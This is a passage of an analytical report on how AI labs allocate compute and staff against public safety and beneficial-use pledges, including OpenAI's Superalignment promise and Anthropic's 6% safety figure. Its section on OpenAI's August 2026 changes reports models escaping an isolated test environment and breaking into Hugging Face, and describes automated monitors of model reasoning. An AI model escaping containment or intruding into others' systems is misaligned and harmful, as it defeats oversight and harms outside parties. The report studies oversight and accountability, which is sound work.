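The true C may have been larger, since Leike counted chips on order. A fairly extreme assumption is that by July 2023 OpenAI had already ordered everything it was running at the end of 2024. C would then be 0.6 GW, and 20% of it every year would still be only 6.3% of capacity at the end of 2025. Capacity has grown since then, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for OpenAI by the end of 2026, of which 0.04 GW would be less than 1%.

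This means OpenAI could keep the pledge late in the four-year period with a small share of its compute. With C at 0.2 GW, its data centres at the end of 2025 could have done all the computing in the smaller version of the promise in about eight days, and in the larger version in about a month. That period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms, especially if it counts safety work of every kind.

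The reported 1% to 2% is less than most versions of the promise required. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, it was about 0.3 GW when the team broke up in May 2024. Spread evenly over four years, even the smaller version of the promise would have taken more than 3% of that capacity. Only a schedule that left most of the compute until the end would have allowed so little, and the announcement included no such schedule.

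### Why the team did not get the chips

The vague terms are part of the explanation. A team asking for more compute at a quarterly review has a much stronger case if it can point to an agreed number for that quarter. The Superalignment team had been promised a percentage of an undisclosed quantity, with no yearly schedule, so OpenAI's managers could refuse each request without clearly breaking the promise. The vagueness made refusal easier, but managers could have settled on a schedule at any time, and they still needed some reason to prefer other uses for the chips.

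Most of Kahn's sources emphasised the loss of Sutskever. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit fired Altman. Sutskever voted for the firing and told Altman the news. Staff rebelled, OpenAI rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after that. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence at OpenAI to argue successfully for its share.

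One source disagreed, saying the team had had compute problems from the beginning. Both accounts may be true, since a shortage that existed in July could have worsened in December. But if this source is right, losing Sutskever can't fully explain the shortage, because the team was short of chips even while he, the company's chief scientist, was leading it. OpenAI has not released its budget records from the second half of 2023, which would settle the question. In either case, the company's public promise was not enough to get the team its compute without a powerful person to argue for it.

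Commercial demand probably mattered too, although the evidence is less direct. Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and writes that more of it would have brought in customers and revenue faster between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, or around $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. At that rate, 0.04 GW corresponds to $400 million a year. This is a crude estimate of what the promise would have cost, because many of the chips were used for research and earned nothing directly. As finance chief, Friar also had an interest in showing that spending on compute pays off. Still, giving the team its fifth in late 2023 would have meant giving up a lot of capacity that customers or other researchers wanted. None of Kahn's sources is on record as saying that particular requests were refused to free compute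 for ChatGPT, so the competing demand may often have come from other research projects.

A more sympathetic explanation is that the team did not yet have good uses for so much compute. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale. If so, it would have been sensible to hold back most of the chips until the methods improved. This explanation fits less well with OpenAI routinely refusing the team's requests when the team's budget was already far below 20%, and with Leike's complaint that the shortage was making the research harder.

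OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about which safety research was worthwhile. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote about testing each new model closely, which Kahn took as a shift away from theoretical work on future systems. OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm. Aaron Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in ending their isolation, but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether safety would get enough priority. Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers had left by that August, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that OpenAI has since dissolved two other safety teams.

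### How much one broken promise can prove

OpenAI fell short of its pledge but may well have increased its spending on alignment, as Leike had expected it to do by a large amount. If alignment research had been using 0.3% of OpenAI's compute before July 2023, for example, a rise to 1.5% would be a fivefold increase and still a small fraction of what OpenAI had promised. The announcement also helped the team recruit, and its researchers published work that they might not otherwise have done. Nobody outside the company can calculate how much the pledge added without knowing what share of compute alignment research used before it, and the effect could be anywhere from zero to large.

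This is also a single case, from a company that went through an unusual crisis four months after making its promise. Another lab with steadier leadership might have kept a similar pledge. Yet in some respects OpenAI's promise had better prospects than most. It specified a figure, which the beneficial-use pledges do not, and it had a time limit, a dedicated team and a sponsor on the board. After breaking it, the company faced a week of bad press, lost some staff and received a letter from five senators.

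Pledges to pursue beneficial uses have one advantage over OpenAI's promise, because many of those uses can earn money. Nobody was going to pay OpenAI for research on controlling a superintelligence that did not yet exist, whereas drug companies will pay for a model that helps them find drugs. A lab could break a promise like OpenAI's and still put plenty of compute into medicine for commercial reasons unrelated to any pledge.

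## How do the labs divide their compute now?

Frontier labs publish very little about how they divide their compute. The most detailed recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that safety research took about 6% of its R&D compute during one week in July. OpenAI has disclosed its total electrical capacity and, since August 2026, roughly how much compute it needs to monitor its riskiest models. Outsiders have to estimate most other figures from chip sales, cloud bills and power use. The share that goes to beneficial uses is even harder to find, because the usual categories group cancer researchers with all other customers.

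### Anthropic's 6%

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026. Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and how labs allocate compute. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and so could help to enforce a slowdown.

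From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The R&D figure excludes inference compute, so safety research took a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute.

Anthropic called 6% a conservative estimate because it did not count research that makes models both safer and more capable. For example, it could have left out a project that taught a model to follow instructions more reliably, however much the project helped with safety. Anthropic also left out a separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models.

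The company added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of chips does not directly measure the effort put into it. This is fair, since a hundred people studying a finished model may well use fewer chips than ten people training the next one.

News reports disagree about a second figure, 12%. IT之家 reports that safety research took about 12% of the compute when Anthropic counted only R&D done by AI systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports instead that AI-driven work of all kinds, not just safety, made up about 12% of all R&D compute. IT之家's version seems more likely, because large training runs use a great deal of compute and mostly count as capability research, so a total that left many of them out would give safety a higher share.

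A week is also a short sample. Suppose a lab uses 100,000 chips for R&D, 6,000 of them for safety research. A training run that used 40,000 of the other chips then ends, and the lab uses those chips to serve customers for two weeks. Safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6% to 10%, although safety research still uses 6,000 chips. One week's data also can't show a trend, so the July figure can't show whether any earlier promise raised the share.

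Anthropic describes its measures as prototypes and says that comparing labs would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that, besides checking the sorting, auditors have to make sure that a company has no other chips they can't see.

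Nobody can calculate from the 6% what share goes to beneficial uses, because the other 94% of R&D compute is everything Anthropic did not classify as safety research. That includes training its next general-purpose model, and would include any project on proteins or crops.

### How much compute each lab has

To convert a share of a lab's R&D compute into a share of its total compute, we need to know how the lab splits its chips between R&D and customers. To convert it into a number of chips, we also need the lab's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the totals for five developers in Nvidia H100 equivalents. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

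| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

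These estimates cover the compute available to each developer for R&D and inference combined, whoever owns the chips. Some chips may be idle at times, and Epoch AI does not model how heavily the labs use them.

The OpenAI estimate is among the more solid. Epoch AI starts with the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed, uses Nvidia's sales to estimate which Nvidia chips OpenAI added each year, and divides the power among them. It checks the result against OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which would rent about 1.64 million H100s at typical prices, very close to the main estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the cloud bill implies 506,000 H100s and the power figure implies 384,000.

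For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI can rely on company statements and filings about the Colossus data centres near Memphis, so its estimate has a narrow range. Its estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI widened the range for Anthropic to allow for error in OpenAI's estimate of its rival.

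Google and Meta own many chips but also use them for advertising, recommendations and other business, and Google rents some out. To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100 equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025 and assumes that 69% were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of that half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. Multiplying 4.98 million by 69% and then by 46% gives the 1.58 million in the table. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's superintelligence lab uses between 33% and 80% of the company's running chips, and calls this estimate "vibe-sy".

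The uncertainty about DeepMind is unfortunate, because the lab made AlphaFold and has an unusually long record in science. Epoch AI tries to include DeepMind's basic research in the total but does not estimate it separately. A large protein project would therefore be counted in the 1.58 million, but no one outside Google could identify it.

Much beneficial work may also take place outside the five developers. Their totals add up to about 6.1 million H100s, out of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. Epoch AI lists biology and robotics models among the likely uses of the rest. If a university or drug company trains its own biology model, that compute won't appear in any frontier lab's accounts, and the organization probably never signed a pledge.

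### From a share of R&D to a share of everything

The split between R&D and inference is less certain than the totals. Epoch AI estimates that R&D took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, or roughly $8 billion and 900,000 H100s. It says research and training took most of Anthropic's compute spending that year but gives no exact share. Alphabet's accounts "weakly" suggest that DeepMind had around 1 million H100s for R&D. The totals for Meta and SpaceXAI combine R&D and inference.

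Safety's share of total compute is its share of R&D compute multiplied by R&D's share of total compute. The table shows this calculation for Anthropic's 6%.

| If R&D takes this share of Anthropic's compute | Safety research takes this share of the total |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 3.6% |
| 75% | 4.5% |

The lower rows would fit what Epoch AI says about 2025. By July 2026 the upper rows may have been closer, because Anthropic needed chips to serve many more customers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year. But Anthropic was also adding chips quickly, so it is hard to say how the split had changed.

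A lab can devote a smaller share of its compute to safety than the fifth OpenAI promised in 2023 and still use more chips for it. If R&D took 60% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and safety research took 6% of that, safety researchers had about 43,000 H100s, or between 30,000 and 62,000 given Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's total. A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was about 20,000 H100s.

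The result also depends on whose chips one counts. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers for many customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's capacity figures probably exclude those computers, which could add as much as a quarter to the total. If half of OpenAI's own compute goes to R&D, adding that quarter would lower the R&D share to 40%, with no change in how any chips are used. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to run its models, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total.

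### Why beneficial uses are hard to count

If a hospital pays for a model that summarises patients' records, the lab would normally class the compute as customer inference, along with compute used to write advertising copy. If the hospital uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft, OpenAI may not count the compute at all.

More detailed records would not necessarily show how much compute goes to beneficial uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a database of all their computing jobs, recording each job's chip-hours, user, model and type of work. The types include R&D, monitoring, and inference for users inside or outside the company. A hospital's job would be recorded as inference for an outside user. To learn that it was medical, the lab would have to look up the customer or read the queries, and labs promise some business customers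 not to keep their queries.

The summary that Larsen and Dean (2026) published in their newsletter a day later includes an invented breakdown of compute use, in which capability R&D takes 64%, serving customers takes 19%, and R&D that does not improve capabilities takes 4%. Most of the rest is used for safeguard classifiers or sits idle. A malaria project could count as serving customers or as either kind of R&D, depending on who ran it and whether it also improved the lab's general models. Larsen and Dean had no reason to list such projects separately, since they want to slow down capability research, not encourage medicine.

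Training is harder still to classify, because all these users share one general-purpose model. Suppose a hypothetical lab splits its compute equally between R&D and inference. Of every 100 chips, it uses 45 to develop general-purpose models, 3 for safety research, and 2 for a protein model that it gives away. It uses another 0.5 to run models for scientists free of charge, 4.5 to serve paying hospitals and drug companies, and 45 to serve other customers. The share of its compute that goes to beneficial uses depends on which of these uses count as beneficial and how much of the general-purpose development is attributed to them.

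| What counts as beneficial | Share of total compute |
|---|---|
| The protein model and free use by scientists | 2.5% |
| The same, plus paying hospitals and drug companies | 7% |
| The same, plus a proportionate share of general-purpose development | 11.5% |
| The same, but with all general-purpose development | 52% |

(Health and science make up 10% of this lab's inference, so the third row adds 10% of its general-purpose development.)

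Every row accurately describes the same lab. The strictest rule comes closest to measuring what a pledge might have added, although the lab could have planned the protein model anyway. But that rule leaves out nearly everything patients get from the lab, because hospitals pay for it.

Defining capability research raises the same difficulty. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they want a definition that still works if companies reframe their activities to avoid it. They would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. Anthropic was similarly cautious when it left dual-purpose research out of its 6%. For a beneficial-use pledge, the cautious choice would be the top row of the table, though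 a company would presumably prefer to publicize the bottom row.

A lab could avoid most of these arguments by reserving a fixed number of chips for scientists or public-interest groups. Outsiders could then compare that number with the lab's total. It would have to be large to make up a noticeable share. A thousand H100s running all year would cost about $17.5 million at $2 an hour, roughly the price Epoch AI assumes for 2024. Most research institutes would welcome that much compute, but it would be only 0.08% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, or 0.06% of OpenAI's. To reserve 1% of its compute, OpenAI would have had to set aside 17,400 H100s, worth about $300 million a year at the same price.

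Companies have more appealing things to report than chip-hours, such as what people do with their models. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives examples of how people have used Claude. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team turned clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Cyber defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software.

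These examples may matter far more to the people involved than any percentage. They also show why compute is a poor measure of good done. Drafting an outbreak report probably takes very little compute, and even a thousand a day might not noticeably change Anthropic's totals. A compute share can measure how much a lab gave up for a purpose, but for work that needs so little compute, the lab may give up almost nothing, whether or not it had made a pledge.

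### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

OpenAI has shown it can change its use of compute within weeks. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, some of its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, did very well in internal tests. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, cites both events as signs of growing risk.

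The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, so that it could strengthen its research systems and test their defences. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run while it ran smaller training jobs and tests. The report gives no end date for that pause.

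The 20% refers to a new monitoring system, which OpenAI says needs "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Automated monitors check a model's written reasoning and internal state for signs of trouble. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and stops the run if they can't clear the alert in that time. The system covers all use of Astra, as well as training and tests in which other advanced models can use tools.

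This 20% is the extra compute that monitoring takes, relative to the work it covers, and is separate from the 20% OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023. If the monitored work takes 10% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring takes another 2%, and if the work takes half, monitoring takes another 10%. OpenAI has not said how much of its compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total.

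The monitors may nevertheless use more chips than a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023, which was about 20,000 H100s. They would need that many to cover inference running on 100,000 H100s, less than 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI told a reporter that it would not pass the cost on to customers.

How much compute moved to safety research is less clear. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety, which could mean chips, staff or both. Stopping a training run does not necessarily give safety researchers more compute, since a company can use the idle chips for customers or other experiments. The two-week halt also lasted less than 4% of a year, so it may have involved only a modest amount of compute. The run on hold could matter more, depending on how long OpenAI waits.

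Still, the evidence that these events changed OpenAI's behaviour is better than any evidence that its pledges did. The changes came within weeks and cost money, and OpenAI itself gave the reasons. Anthropic offers a rough comparison because it had signed the same White House and Seoul commitments but did not pause, arguing that its existing safeguards were good enough. The break-in and Astra's results set OpenAI apart that summer, rather than anything it had promised society. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two companies, and their managers may simply have judged the risks differently.

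OpenAI's written promises may have helped a little. Its safety framework defined a "critical" level in advance, so managers had a standard to measure Astra against, although OpenAI is now rewriting the document. The company also had selfish reasons to act, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just let its models break into another firm. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

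OpenAI stopped some of its most important training in the middle of a race with its rivals, so labs can't easily excuse vague pledges by claiming that their chips are too committed to move. But OpenAI moved the chips to monitoring its own models, which protects the company as well as everyone else. Its managers would not feel the same pressure to move chips in response to a malaria outbreak.

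## Have hiring and team changes followed the pledges?

Outsiders can see more of how a lab assigns its staff than of how it uses its chips, because staff update their profiles, talk to reporters and leave. But few of the visible changes match the pledges. Anthropic has a team for beneficial uses, but its head took charge at least 18 months after the company signed the White House commitments. OpenAI started a science unit two years after signing and dissolved it within eight months. Google has broken up the team behind AlphaFold, and Meta laid off its protein researchers shortly before it signed.

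### Where the evidence comes from

Companies announce new teams but seldom announce that they have closed one. Meta had closed its protein team months before the Financial Times found out. Anyone who relies on announcements will therefore count too many openings and too few closures. A new team may also consist mostly of people who were already doing similar work elsewhere in the company, in which case the company has mainly relabelled existing staff.

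Job postings are more specific because they list duties and pay. But companies also advertise to replace people who leave and sometimes withdraw a posting without hiring anyone. Anthropic's posting for an *Applied AI Engineer, Beneficial Deployments* no longer accepts applications, but that doesn't show whether anyone was hired.

That job paid $280,000 to $300,000 a year plus equity. Renting a thousand H100s for a year costs about as much as 60 such salaries, and that many chips would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's compute. A lab can staff a visible team for a tiny fraction of what it spends on chips, so a new team is weak evidence that the lab has given up much.

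Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, go back to before the pledges, so a researcher could in principle compare how many people listed health or climate work in 2022 and in 2026. But some staff have no profile, others don't update theirs, and a title such as "research scientist" could cover almost any kind of work. Departures are easier to date, but reporters write about famous people who leave far more often than about their replacements, and those who speak publicly about leaving are often unhappy.

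### Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team

Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team, was the founding director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, which she left in February 2025. Kelly (2025) writes in *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* that the team had worked with more than 100 organisations by December 2025.

Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team was still active in late November 2026. Its web page lists four areas of work: global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education. Partners get free or discounted use of Claude and help from Anthropic's technical staff. The page doesn't give a headcount, so readers can't use it to work out the team's share of Anthropic's staff.

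Some of this work looks like what a pledge ought to add, because a lab interested only in sales would probably start with other projects. Anthropic says it chose areas where the market alone is unlikely to deliver the full benefits. In the life sciences, the team concentrates on patients whom drug companies tend to overlook, such as people with rare or neglected tropical diseases. Fewer than 5% of the more than 7,000 rare diseases have an approved treatment.

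The team's areas only partly match the pledges, though. The White House commitments and the G7 code both mention health, education and climate change, but climate change is not among the team's four areas. Anthropic says it picked the areas that best combine humanitarian benefit with progress achievable soon. It presents the team as part of its duty as a public benefit corporation and doesn't mention the White House or G7 pledges.

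The team is also commercially useful to Anthropic. The company has advertised for a *Product Manager, Beneficial Deployments* to "drive Claude's adoption and impact" among nonprofits, schools and health organisations. The *Solutions Marketing Lead, Beneficial Deployments* would position Claude as those groups' "trusted AI partner", and a copy of the posting on a job site lists "demand generation campaigns" for Anthropic's science grants among the duties. A nonprofit that gets a discount today may pay full price later, and students who learn on Claude may ask their employers for it. These benefits don't make the work less useful to the people it helps, but they give Anthropic a reason to do it without any pledge.

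Anthropic's life sciences division is more openly commercial. Its head, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, has said he wants "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude, according to The Executive Brief's *John Jumper exits Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. In April 2026 Anthropic paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees. That is more than $40 million per employee, though the price also covered the start-up's technology. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid so much to keep a promise that it could satisfy with a few grants.

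### OpenAI for Science

On 2 September 2025, Kevin Weil, until then OpenAI's chief product officer, announced a unit called OpenAI for Science. He planned to hire "a small team of academics" and pair them with a small team of researchers to show that AI models could speed up basic science (Weil, 2025). In January 2026 the unit released Prism, a web app for scientists.

Weil left on 17 April 2026, writing that OpenAI was "decentralizing" the unit into other research teams. WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* reported that OpenAI was also closing Prism as a separate product and moving a team of about ten people. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reported that the team went to Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

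OpenAI said the change would bring the science work directly into the groups that build its models, products and infrastructure. Quartz (2026) linked it to wider cuts before a possible IPO. OpenAI had just closed Sora, a video app that reportedly used about $1 million of compute a day, and was focusing on coding and business products.

OpenAI continued its science work. In October 2026, its *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described research with Scripps Research and the company PerturbAI on data from millions of brain cells. In November, its *Our new blog for science* invited researchers to share what they were finding by using AI. OpenAI may have more people working on science now than when it had a science unit. But those people no longer have their own executive, and the Superalignment team's trouble getting chips suggests this can matter when managers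 divide up resources.

### AlphaFold and Google DeepMind

DeepMind started work on AlphaFold in 2018, so the pledges did not lead it to create its best-known science team. They also did not keep the team together, as the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had broken it up. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, most of the original authors had moved to other projects, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

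Many of those who stayed at Google or its parent, Alphabet, still do science. Some moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and others to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. The rest went to projects built around Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and his colleague Jonas Adler joined a group trying to improve Google's coding models before both decided to leave for Anthropic. Unlike a transfer from proteins to fusion, their move to coding is a clear case of a lab shifting people from a beneficial use to commercial competition.

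DeepMind still has an AI for Science team, led by Pushmeet Kohli, who founded the team. He told the Financial Times that DeepMind had spent nine years organising projects around "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini systems to help scientists in many fields. These systems could eventually help more people than another specialised program would. The change also makes it harder to count the staff working on science, since an engineer who improves Gemini may be helping both biologists and advertisers.

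DeepMind told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*). Scientists outside the company were not especially worried. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School, said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold dominated, was not surprised, but he said many related problems remain unsolved, such as how proteins change shape.

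Money may have mattered too. Scientific American also noted reports of friction inside Google over Demis Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away, because it had brought prestige but little direct revenue. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), the new job should let him focus more on science.

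Microsoft's AI for Good Lab also belongs to a series of philanthropic programmes that began before the pledges, with AI for Earth in 2017. AI for Health, for which Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft its research point, started in 2020. Microsoft could therefore score well on the eighth White House commitment without creating a team or hiring anyone.

### The closure of Meta's protein team

About a dozen scientists at Meta worked on ESMFold, a language model that predicted protein structures, and used it to build a database of more than 600 million of them. *Meta axed his AI biology research team* (Goldman, 2024) dates the team's closure to August 2023. If so, Meta closed a biology team within weeks of signing the White House commitments on 21 July, which seems at first to be the clearest example of a company breaking its promise.

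News of the protein-folding team's closure came out in August. The original Financial Times report, *Meta disbands protein-folding team in shift towards commercial AI*, cited three people familiar with the restructuring, who said that Meta had disbanded the team that spring. The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead* gives the same timing for the lay-offs. Meta therefore cut the team before it made the promise, so the closure can't count as a breach.

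The team was also only a dozen people, in a company that had about 86,000 employees at the end of 2022. They were among the more than 20,000 people Meta laid off in what Mark Zuckerberg called its "year of efficiency". Managers may have given little thought to protein research in particular, although the Financial Times saw the closure as a sign that Meta was giving up pure science for moneymaking products. Meta's later pledge did not keep the group at the company, but Alexander Rives and other former members went on to found EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million to continue similar work.

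### Departures from safety teams

Many of OpenAI's safety staff left, even though the pledges deal mainly with safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there until April 2024, estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. By his estimate, only about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included the leaders of the Superalignment team, co-founder John Schulman, and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu.

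OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so 30 people would have been around 4% of its staff. The company was growing quickly, so the 16 were at most 2% the following August. These shares are rough, since Kokotajlo was a critic working from his own knowledge of who did what. He was describing what had happened to a particular group, so his total may leave out people who joined later, and it doesn't include staff who worked on the safety of existing products. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record on safety but did not give a competing figure.

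In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. Dent (2026) repeated the claim in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI disputes it and says the team still exists, according to an updated article (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

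That autumn David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate more like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had committed a "breach of trust" by breaking its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

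The departures show that OpenAI's public commitment to safety did not keep many of the people hired to work on it, but neither they nor the team changes establish that the company does less safety work than it did in 2023. A company can lose well-known people and merge their teams while assigning more staff to the same problems. In August 2026, in the middle of these changes, OpenAI halted some training and moved resources towards safety.

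### Why a lab might form a science team anyway

Revenue is an obvious reason, and investors evidently expect some. *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Weil sought a valuation of at least $750 million for a new AI science company after leaving OpenAI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in science and engineering. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply compute. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company, his team could make choices that were not purely in its financial interest. So even where investors will fund science, a large company may have more profitable work for its staff.

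A lab may also want prestige. AlphaFold fits this explanation well, since DeepMind chose a famous problem with a clear test, succeeded, won a Nobel Prize and moved on. A pledge to solve society's problems would be a reason to stay for the less glamorous work of turning protein structures into medicines, though Isomorphic Labs does some of that work for profit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices attract talented people and that other companies then copy the practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it because it happens quietly.

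Amodei is relying on his own experience of hiring, and he has an interest in believing that his company improves its rivals. But the mechanism is plausible, since the best researchers can choose where to work and some care what their work is for. If he is right, a beneficial-use team could be worth its cost to a lab even if it never brought in a customer. Rivals might start similar teams to compete for the same people, whether or not they had signed a pledge.

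The argument works better for practices than for pledges. Seven companies accepted the White House commitments on the same day, so a candidate could not have used them to decide between Google and Anthropic. A candidate could use the fact that one company had a team working on treatments for neglected diseases. Recent moves by researchers are weak evidence either way. Anthropic hired Jumper and two of his AlphaFold colleagues, but at least two of the three had already switched to coding at Google, so they may not have moved to do science.

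These motives can overlap in a single team, but they lead to different predictions.

| Main reason for the team | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Staff numbers follow sales, and the team favours diseases whose patients or insurers can pay |
| Prestige | The team takes on famous problems and shrinks once it has solved them |
| Recruitment | The team grows after the lab loses candidates to a rival that has one |
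| A pledge | The team grows soon after the lab signs, works on the purposes it named, and survives cuts elsewhere |

OpenAI for Science fits the last row badly because it started late and did not survive the company's move towards coding and business products. Anthropic's team fits better because it works partly on unprofitable diseases and has lasted, though it has not yet been through a serious round of cuts. Its timing also matches the rise in what Claude could do for scientists at least as well as it matches a promise from 2023.

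Yearly headcounts for each unit, going back to about 2021, would show whether growth sped up after a lab signed a pledge. Internal records would be better evidence. If a manager had asked in the autumn of 2023 for ten more people to work on climate, cited the White House commitment and got them, that would be strong evidence of an effect, even if the team never appeared in a press release.

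## Do publication records show a shift towards beneficial uses?

Unlike figures on compute or staff, research papers are public, dated and go back well before the pledges, so anyone can count, for example, the medical papers Google's staff published in 2021. But no published study appears to have tested whether the labs shifted their research towards health, climate or similar problems after July 2023. The most closely related studies give little reason to think they did. These studies also suggest that the labs began publishing less at about that time, which makes later records harder to interpret.

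### How to measure what a lab works on

Researchers first have to decide which papers belong to a company. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that 27.65% of papers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, had at least one industry author, while 2.68% had only industry authors. The number of "industry papers" can therefore differ tenfold depending on whether papers with co-authors from outside industry are counted.

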